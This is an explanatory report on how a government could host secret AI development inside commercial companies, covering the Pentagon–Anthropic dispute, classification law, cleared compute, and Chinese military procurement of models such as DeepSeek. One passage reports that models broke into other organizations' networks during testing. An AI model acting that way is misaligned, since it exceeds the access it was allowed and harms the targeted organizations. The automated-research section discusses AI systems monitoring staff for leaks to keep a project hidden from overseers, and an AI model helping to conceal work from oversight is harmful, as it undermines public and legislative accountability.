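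In April 2026 German mentioned a recent report that the Pentagon was discussing training language models on secret data, and noted that it drew immediate criticism. Public evidence of such training is still limited to reported discussions. The Pentagon described its May agreements as putting models onto classified networks, which the retrieval method makes possible without training them on secret data.

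Training a model on secret files would matter more than any other step in the American record. If a company's engineers did the training, it would fully qualify as a hosted program. It would also be hard to notice, because a classified network where engineers are training a model on secret files seems much the same from outside as one where a model looks them up.

### The Anthropic dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it could join GenAI.mil only if it dropped its usage restrictions and allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026,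 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

The two sides met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic still refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

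OpenAI announced its own classified agreement that evening. Talks with Anthropic continued. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here."

Hegseth had used two laws that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and both cases began on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do this, and noted that the government had dropped its main theory, that the company had a back door into deployed models. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them. The ruling made her suspension permanent and refused the government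 even a short delay, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The second case, heard by the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition covers manipulation by "any person." The government argued that Lin's decision did not affect this designation because the designation was a separate action under a separate statute, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without bad intent, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. It took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might stop working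 during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to address deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the same concern. CCIA is a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, so its concern is unsurprising, but it describes the majority as considering Anthropic's actions and not its motives, which supports Henderson's point.

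The rulings contradict each other more than the technical facts do. As Lin found, Anthropic cannot access or change a model after delivery. But the company decides during training what the model will refuse to do, and the government argued that Anthropic might build in its own policy judgments without telling anyone. The Pentagon's tests are the obvious protection against this, and the administrative record contained no explanation of why they would be insufficient.

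Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but they don't allow Trump's government-wide ban or let the Pentagon bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Neither ruling is necessarily final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. Congress might also step in. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defense spending bill would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

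On September 10, with the dispute still in court, Michael said that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other companies' models, including everything on Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

### What the dispute shows about leverage

The government could hurt Anthropic badly but couldn't make it accept the terms. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood, though this estimate may be high because the company was seeking an injunction. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic still kept both restrictions, and the government changed suppliers.

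The Pentagon's ability to change suppliers limited what Anthropic's refusal achieved. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's agreement followed within hours of the deadline. Replacing a model already in use was slower. The Pentagon missed Trump's six-month target, and Michael admitted that relying on one company had been a mistake. The Pentagon has now signed eight companies, so another refusal would disrupt it less. A company has the most bargaining power when only it can do the work, which might be the case when it has a new and unusually capable model. That may be why officials kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos.

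Anthropic could refuse publicly because the disagreement was about general terms for publicly known work. Amodei could discuss autonomous weapons in an essay without revealing any operation. An executive who objected to a particular secret task would have to explain the objection to cleared officials or resign without giving the reason. The record therefore contains only public refusals, and a company that has never objected publicly may have accepted objectionable requests or never received any.

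Even a private question carried some risk. During the dispute, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The court record doesn't show whether the question was about ethics, law or Claude's ability to do the task. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use, but Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for treating the company as hostile. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their products.

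Companies that refuse the government's terms have uncertain legal protection. Lin's ruling allows the government to drop such a company but not to punish it for arguing in public. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the same refusal can justify a security designation. Anthropic has told the appeals court that this decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

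The dispute is not evidence that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance or weapons that kill on their own, because officials had another plausible motive. They did not want a supplier to have a say in military decisions, and they objected when Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that they could call the company for permission when they needed an exception. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it wanted neither mass surveillance nor such weapons, though his denial proves little. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* repeats it.

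### Powers to compel and to silence

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other orders. An AI company could have to give a government project first claim on its chips. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the act to make developers report on very large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

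The act is better suited to obtaining an existing product than to making a company invent one. It does not cover employment contracts, so the government could not use it to stop engineers from quitting. Under Commerce Department rules, a company can usually reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. The first exception would protect a company asked to run a capability program, because the state by definition wants something the company does not sell. The second might have helped Anthropic, which could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms. Hegseth used the designation instead of the act, so neither court had to rule on that argument. The executive branch wrote these rules and could change them.

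Courts have not settled whether a judge can order a company to build something. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused and argued its case publicly. The FBI withdrew its request the next month after getting into the phone another way.

The government can silence a company more easily if the company has already agreed to the work. It can classify information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. A company that accepts a classified contract takes on secrecy obligations, and its cleared employees sign nondisclosure agreements and can go to prison for disclosing what they learn. Research that a company funds and conducts itself generally falls outside this system. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear weapons by treating information about their design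 as secret whoever produces it, but Congress has passed no such law for AI.

For its most sensitive work, the Pentagon can set up an unacknowledged special access program, whose existence is secret. The Pentagon must normally report these programs to the defense committees in Congress, but the secretary of defense can restrict some reports to the committees' senior members. Securities law lets the government excuse a publicly traded company from certain accounting requirements when national security is involved. An AI company could therefore lawfully take on a secret project that only a few people outside the executive branch know about.

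Patent secrecy orders are much narrower. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, one year at a time. About six thousand orders have been in force in recent years. They apply to inventions in patent applications, but AI companies can keep their training methods as trade secrets and never file, so the government would have little use for the act against a company that already publishes almost nothing about how it trains its models.

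EFF, a digital rights group, responded to a Biden White House memorandum on AI and national security by warning that officials might classify the data used to train commercial models and require companies, under penalty of law, to keep their algorithms secret. EFF gave no example of this happening. The government would need no new law to do this through contracts.

These powers make it much more practical for the government to run a program inside a willing company than an unwilling one. It is unclear whether the government has the authority to order a company to develop something new, and a company that resists can go to court, where the dispute may become public. Once a company agrees, the government has well-established ways to keep the work secret.

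### Which arrangements the record demonstrates

The American record clearly shows ordinary purchases. GenAI.mil provides office staff with versions of products that anyone can buy. The NSA's reported use of Mythos would also involve a finished model, whatever the agency did with it.

There is equally clear evidence of acknowledged classified work. The Pentagon and the companies announced the May 2026 agreements themselves, and Anthropic and the government agreed in court on the basic facts about Claude Gov. Some of this work goes beyond buying. OpenAI's 2025 contract was for developing prototypes, and the drone challenge is a capability program that uses commercial models. Neither is evidence that OpenAI has trained a frontier model to government order. The reported discussions about training on secret data are a possible step toward that, but they don't show that such a program exists.

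No public evidence shows that there is an unacknowledged development project at an American AI company. This lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think none exists, because the law allows such projects and a well-run one would leave no contract notice or press release. A dispute like Anthropic's might expose one, but only if someone broke the secrecy rules.

The record also does not show a company's ordinary business serving as cover. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to both the public and the military, but the military sales are announced, and nobody has identified suspicious activity that was passed off as part of the public business. Evidence of cover would have to come from outside these contracts, such as computers, staff or spending beyond what a company needs to serve its known customers.

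## Cleared computers and staff: what a hidden development project would need

No case of secret development is known, but outsiders can work out roughly what it would take because the rules on classified work are public and companies describe some of their work under them. Running a finished model on a classified network takes approved computers and some support staff. Developing a large model in secret would also take weeks of computing on thousands of chips and researchers who know what they are building.

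### Clearances and compartments

A company needs a facility clearance before any of its staff can see classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, or DCSA (2023), defines this clearance as a decision that a company is eligible for access. A company cannot apply for one itself, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it. The company's senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats need personal clearances, and the government checks that foreign owners don't have too much influence.

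A cleared company may not use its clearance in advertising, but it may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. The rules also let the company limit who knows about its work. An agency can request a limited clearance that covers one narrowly defined contract, and officials will confirm it only to that agency. The company can exclude some senior managers from access, so part of its leadership may not know what a contract is for.

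For its most sensitive work, an agency can set up a compartment, which restricts access to people on a named list. An engineer who isn't on the list may not see the material, even with a Top Secret clearance. The Pentagon's special access programs are compartments. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the Pentagon to send Congress a yearly report with each program's requested budget, a brief description and its main milestones. The description could easily leave out which company's chips a program uses.

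### Isolated clouds

Classified data also needs its own computers. These are usually cut off from the public internet, and vetted staff run them. In 2014, Amazon opened what it calls the first isolated commercial cloud for classified work.

Ten years later, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network that only the US government could reach. A Microsoft executive said it was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, though the intelligence agencies still had to test and approve it (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). The model could read files but not learn from them.

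Microsoft was deploying a finished model rather than developing a new one, but it worked on the system for 18 months before announcing it. The work included overhauling a supercomputer it already had in Iowa. A company could prepare a secret project the same way and never announce it.

Classified AI services have grown greatly since then, and eight companies agreed in May 2026 to deploy AI on the Pentagon's secret networks. Some suppliers also keep a technical role after delivery. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company will run and update its own safety filters in the classified cloud.

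Amazon has announced the largest expansion, with plans to spend up to $50 billion on government computing. This would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, which handles sensitive unclassified data. Construction was due to begin in 2026. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), 1.3 gigawatts could run roughly a million H100-equivalents, about as many as Meta's main AI lab was using at the end of 2025. Amazon has not said how much of this capacity will be classified, and agencies will use some of it for simulations and data analysis, but Amazon also lists model training among the services. An agency with enough of that capacity could train a large model as acknowledged classified work in a publicly known region, and would need no civilian cover.

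The reported plan to train models on classified data would also need cleared computers. In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* described a secure data center where a copy of a model would be trained on the data, according to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Pentagon would still own the data, though company staff with clearances might see it in rare cases. The Decoder reported that the Pentagon planned to test the models on unclassified data first. The Pentagon did not comment.

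### How much computing a company could divert

Classified data has to stay on cleared computers, but most of the work on a new model doesn't need it. A company could train a general model on ordinary chips, using public text and code, then copy the weights to an isolated region and train the model further on classified files. The first stage would need far more chips than the second. If the company kept the first stage secret, that stage would be an undeclared use.

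Suppose the company has a million H100-equivalents. This is realistic for a leading developer: Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using 1.19 million and OpenAI 1.74 million. The company assigns 3 percent of its chips, or 30,000, to the secret project for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is:

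30,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ operations

The speed is a rough assumption. An H100 can in theory do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision format, five times the figure used here. Real training is slower because chips wait for data from one another and developers do much of the arithmetic at higher precision.

The largest training run publicly known in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so undisclosed runs may be much larger. The table shows the share of the fleet the company would need to match different targets in 90 days.

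| Share of the fleet | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30,000 | 9 × 10²⁵ | About a fifth of Grok 4 |
| 16% | 160,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Equal to Grok 4 |
| 80% | 800,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4 plus one more year of growth |

Three percent of the fleet would therefore be more than enough to adapt a finished model, and could train a substantial specialized one from scratch, but it would not produce a new frontier model. A state that wanted a secret frontier model would have to take so much of the company's capacity that the company's commercial work would suffer. The share needed for each kind of project would fall as fleets grow, and OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025.

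The calculation covers only the final training run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and other labs show a similar pattern. A secret project starting from nothing would have to pay for such experiments too. One inside a company could rely on experiments the company had already run for its commercial models, which is a strong reason for a state to place its project there.

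The cost would be fairly easy to absorb. A 90-day run on 30,000 chips would use about 65 million chip-hours. At roughly $2 per chip-hour, close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, the run would cost about $130 million, less than the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies.

A company could reassign chips to training a secret model without changing how a site looks. The building, substation and cooling equipment are already there, and the chips would otherwise be busy with commercial work. Their power use might shift with the workload, but 30,000 H100-equivalents would draw only about 30 to 45 megawatts, at a company whose fleet draws more than a gigawatt. Outside estimates of fleet size are also too imprecise to reveal that 30,000 had been taken off commercial work. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 842,000 to 1,717,000.

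People inside the company would be more likely to notice. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If a company with the same split took 3 percent of all its chips from research alone, researchers would lose 6 percent of theirs, and some might ask where the chips had gone.

### Who would have to know

The number of people who must know about a secret run depends on how the company divides the work. Technicians who keep the chips running may need only a job name and a schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so many of these technicians work for cloud companies and have little reason to know what a customer is training. The people who choose the data, write the practice tasks and test the results would learn much more, as would the managers who decide which projects get chips.

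AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* considers the security that a secret national AI project would need. It relies on a report from the research institute RAND that sets out five levels of protection for AI models. The fifth is meant to withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services, which can combine hacking, recruited insiders and tampered hardware. A project at that level might need guarded buildings, isolated computers and a ban on phones. But Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that only small groups working directly on the most advanced models would have to follow such rules. Most lab work does not require access to a model's full weights.

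Keeping a project's existence secret is harder than stopping thieves from copying a model, which is the problem Nevo was discussing. An engineer who never touches the weights may still guess the project's purpose from a strange set of test questions. Some precautions also increase the number of people involved. For example, the NSA began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013.

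A hosted program would not have to persuade top engineers to move to a separate government laboratory. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that such engineers would sooner join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. Inside a company, they could keep their desks, salaries and colleagues, and their presence there would need no explanation.

Some company staff already work on both commercial and military AI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records that the news site obtained by suing the government. The records cover the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies." One stated aim was the "iterative refinement of frontier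 AI models" for fields such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. A February 27, 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place engineers with military commands.

This arrangement could influence a company's models without a separate secret training run. A researcher with a clearance might hear in a briefing that analysts struggle with a certain kind of radar image, then suggest training the next general model on similar public images. Few colleagues would need to know why. The contracts are evidence that such an exchange is possible, but not that it has changed any product.

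In the same records, The Intercept found that later versions of the agreements added new items for the companies to deliver, but the government had blacked out the descriptions. The Pentagon would probably not have released a contract whose existence was secret.

### Vetting and foreign-born researchers

Background checks can take months or years, and they exclude many of the people an AI project would want. Non-citizens do not qualify for a US security clearance, according to the archived official guidance in *Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) for Non-U.S. Citizens*. An agency can make a rare exception for someone with an unusual skill that it urgently needs and cannot find in a citizen. Even then, the Pentagon rules reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) allow access only up to Secret, not Top Secret.

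AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers took their first degree in China. Some have since become American citizens and can apply for clearance, but a secret project that needed much of a company's research staff would still have to exclude a large share of them. A team of thirty would be easier to fill with citizens, though the one person who had solved the relevant problem before might not be eligible.

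*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the best-known study of security inside the labs, is much more pessimistic about keeping anything secret. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, executives and former intelligence officers, and concludes that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. It also describes Silicon Valley gossip as a surprisingly reliable guide to coming advances. One former researcher said that the government didn't really know what was going on in the labs, and that labs tried to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government.

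The study argues for much tighter security, and readers cannot easily check its strongest claims because most of these sources are anonymous. If the study is even partly right, China might learn about a program that stayed hidden from the American public. That would defeat much of the purpose of a program meant to surprise China, but not of one meant to avoid a domestic controversy.

### Employee dissent

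Employees have forced a company out of military AI work before. In 2018, Google was the most prominent contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. After a staff petition and several resignations, Google said it would not renew its part in the program (Axios, *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached*, 2018).

A smaller Maven contractor, the startup Clarifai, kept going despite objections. Staff grew uncomfortable as they realized that Maven had a military application, and some resented that the company had gone ahead without reopening the discussion. Clarifai's chief executive, Matt Zeiler, said that two people asked to leave the project. In June 2018 Amy Liu, an employee on the project, complained to the Defense Department that Clarifai had suffered a security breach, then spoke to *Wired*. BloombergQuint's *How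 One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* reports that Liu said the contract was worth $7 million for six months.

Axios, drawing on *Wired*'s reporting, said that someone in Russia had hacked Clarifai and that the company had not immediately told the Pentagon. Clarifai replied that it had notified the Pentagon and had told everyone on the project what the work was. Either way, a single employee made the company's part in a sensitive project public.

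These cases are weaker evidence about secret programs than they appear. Google's staff could organize a petition because thousands of them could learn about Maven and discuss it. An engineer who objects to work in a compartment can't tell most colleagues why. People who dislike military work can also refuse to join or, like two at Clarifai, ask to leave, so the team that remains is more willing than the company as a whole.

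Dissent has also become less effective. Tech workers rallied behind Anthropic during its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon and urged other companies to take the same position, according to Bloomberg Government. But Google, which had given up Maven in 2018, signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon weeks later. Engineers at a company that openly does a lot of military work also have less reason to be surprised by one more restricted project.

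### Whether automated research would make secrecy easier

A project that used AI systems in place of most of its engineers would have fewer people to keep quiet. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, makes this argument about companies that might want to hide very rapid AI progress, but it also applies to a hosted program. A few senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move the displaced engineers to other teams to avoid a conspicuous wave of departures. It could record everything the AI workers did, erase their memories, and use other AI systems to watch the remaining staff for signs of leaking. It would also have to replace fewer foreign researchers with people it could clear.

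The necessary AI tools are partly in place. Insiders told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that included researchers from the leading companies. One company employee had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks, far more than he could have made alone. The participants disagreed about whether automation would speed up progress dramatically or level off. Even without a dramatic speedup, the tools would be enough for a small secret team if they could do the work of most of its engineers.

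The essay acknowledges that companies may need customers to improve their models and certainly need them to attract investors, so hiding the best model is expensive. This matters less for a hosted program because the government can pay and the company can keep selling its other products. But government money brings in officials who want to know how it is being spent, which adds back some of the people that automation removed.

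Espionage is a more serious problem. AI workers don't gossip, but foreign hackers can break into the computers they run on and steal a complete and valuable record of their work. Replacing people with AI also uses more chips. A project that needed 3 percent of the fleet for training might need much more to run thousands of AI workers.

Leaks would remain possible as long as anyone knew about the project. The essay argues that an employee who raised the alarm probably wouldn't be believed, because the public hears exaggerated claims about AI all the time. A commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's research output or internal messages. Taking such proof from a classified project would probably be a crime.

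The essay also assumes that AI workers will do whatever they are told. Commercial models refuse some government requests, though a developer can train them out of much of this behavior. Containing the models may be harder. The Intercept notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' networks during testing. If a secret project's AI workers did the same, the victims' investigations might expose the project.

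Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so a secret model would not be unusual just because the public couldn't use it. According to the 2025 essay, internal models were rarely much better than public ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview suggests that the gap can now matter to governments, since senior officials heard about its hacking abilities before the public did. Outsiders cannot measure the gap reliably because most of the evidence is what companies choose to disclose. Toner and colleagues warn that if AI research accelerates, the gap could widen with few visible effects until the new systems begin operating outside the company.

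## State direction of AI companies in China

An American AI company can refuse a government request, complain publicly and go to court, as Anthropic did in 2026. Chinese companies have much less protection from their government, so China is an obvious place to look for a state program inside a commercial AI company. There is plenty of evidence that the Chinese state has power over its AI companies and that its armed forces use their models, but much less that officials have had a leading company develop something in secret.

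### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian firms, universities and research serve military modernization. It grew out of a policy Deng Xiaoping began in 1978, which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods in order to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has since made it central to his defense policy.

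*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study, describes two goals of military-civil fusion. The government wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on civilian technology, and it wants civilian firms to compete with the state conglomerates that have long dominated arms production. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but the goals appear unchanged. Much of military-civil fusion is therefore procurement reform. It does not oblige every company to work for the PLA, and the state's power to compel a company to do so comes largely from other sources.

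### Powers over a company and their known uses

As a buyer, the PLA has only a customer's power, because companies choose whether to bid. Many do, because registered military suppliers can get subsidies, prestige and access to contracts that never go to public tender. Procurement has by far the most documented uses of any channel, because the PLA publishes many of its procurement notices.

The state can influence a company's decisions by owning part of it. State funds can buy shares, vote them and appoint directors, and even a tiny stake can come with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that leading Chinese AI developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing.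 A company that depends on such money has a reason to please officials. But governments also subsidize industries just to help them grow, so the money is not evidence that the state ordered military research.

The Communist Party has organizations inside companies. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for party activities, and party rules call for a branch wherever three or more party members work. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, its formal role is narrower, mainly promoting party policy and encouraging the company to obey the law. A party secretary who is also a senior manager could pass on a request without a contract or written order. This would suit a secret program, but outsiders would have little chance of documenting it. The presence of a party branch is not evidence of such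 a program, because almost every large company has one.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law does not specify whether cooperation includes building a new tool. American law is also unclear on this, but an American company could ask a court to decide, while a Chinese company would have little hope of winning such a case against the intelligence services.

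Since 2021, a related rule has required Chinese companies to report newly found flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Late that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, software used on computers worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because it had not informed the ministry promptly. The episode shows that the state punishes companies that neglect such duties, but it also suggests that engineers at a large Chinese company were following ordinary professional habits rather than waiting for instructions.

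Officials also influence which chips companies use. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that Beijing has issued guidance to limit Chinese labs' use of foreign chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to running their finished models on more domestic chips. This is documented state direction, but its purpose is industrial self-sufficiency. Officials could use the same influence to reward a lab for taking on a secret project. If the reward were extra computing power from a state-subsidized data center, it would look like ordinary support for the industry.

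The last channel is control over travel. Chinese authorities can stop individuals from leaving the country. Press reports in early 2025 said that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States and that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Travel controls helped the Soviet Union keep Biopreparat secret. But a government worried about foreign recruiters or the loss of trade secrets would impose them too, so they are weak evidence that a lab does secret military work.

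### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices using keyword searches and a language model, and people checked the cases where the two methods disagreed. They counted a contract as AI-related if it might support the development or use of AI or autonomous systems, so the dataset includes contracts for drones, robots, data processing and virtual-reality simulators as well as language models.

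In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. The study looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries' contracts as their parent organizations', and sorted them by self-reported ownership.

| | Organizations | Share of the 338 | Total value, where stated | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | 12% | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 16% | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
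| Private vendors | 243 | 72% | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Private vendors were the most numerous and won the most contracts, 764. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. State firms, however, earned more than twice as much as private vendors. Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were state firms or research institutions with long-standing military ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, the most of any state firm.

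Some of the suppliers look entirely civilian. Tsinghua University won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian institute that tracks military links at Chinese universities had rated it low risk. In other cases, the civilian label is misleading. Sichuan Tengden, which the study counts as a private vendor, sold the PLA a complete combat drone. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state institute that designs fighter aircraft, and two regional governments have invested heavily in it.

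iFlytek Digital, the private vendor with the most contracts, shows how hard ownership can be to establish. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company that also trains language models. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but the people who ultimately benefited from the new ownership were iFlytek executives. The company's twenty contracts included systems for translating speech and supporting decisions.

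Published notices are a poor sample for judging secret work because they exclude classified contracts. A firm that performs well on a public tender may then receive private ones. The data also lacks a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023, about a quarter of the notices give no price, and the study did not classify the 1,222 organizations that won only one contract. McFaul and colleagues say the sample may not represent Chinese military purchasing as a whole.

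The published contracts that state a price total $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. A 90-day training run on 30,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $130 million at American prices. Contracts of this size can pay for a drone simulator or a translation system, but few if any of those published could pay for training a large model. If the PLA were paying a leading lab to train one, the contract would almost certainly be missing from this sample.

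In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA requests from the same two years, rather than who won contracts. They found demand for AI in every military domain, including tools to help commanders make decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. The requests show what units wanted, but not whether anyone delivered it or whether it worked.

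### DeepSeek in military and police tenders

DeepSeek became internationally famous in January 2025, after the period the first Georgetown study covered. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports a search of a PLA procurement platform. Over about six months, the search found dozens of notices that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day for goods of every kind, but it shows deliberate interest in one company's models. Reuters, which received the study early, saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. It could not verify all the tenders Jamestown found.

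Private contractors won most of the DeepSeek work. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker eligible for classified projects. The company builds its machines mainly around Huawei's processors and supplies the hardware that models like DeepSeek's run on.

Researchers at military institutions disagree about how useful the models are. Supporters value them because they need little computing power and can run on Chinese chips. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy warned that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small drones, and that the V3 model reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Other evaluators complained of unstable response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. These papers read like complaints from people working with a general commercial product, although an army with a secret, purpose-built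 alternative might still publish them.

Chinese police are also testing DeepSeek. Police journals describe it analyzing faces, vehicles and crowds in surveillance video and predicting where trouble may arise. According to Cheung and Lau, most of these uses are still pilots, and officers mainly use the model for basic work such as drafting documents.

In research published in April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reviewed three years of military procurement documents and found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate text, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack," and another request concerned propaganda and psychological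 operations.

The equipment in these documents is sometimes modest. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. That is enough to run such models and adapt smaller ones, but not to train a frontier model.

### Installing a model and working for the army

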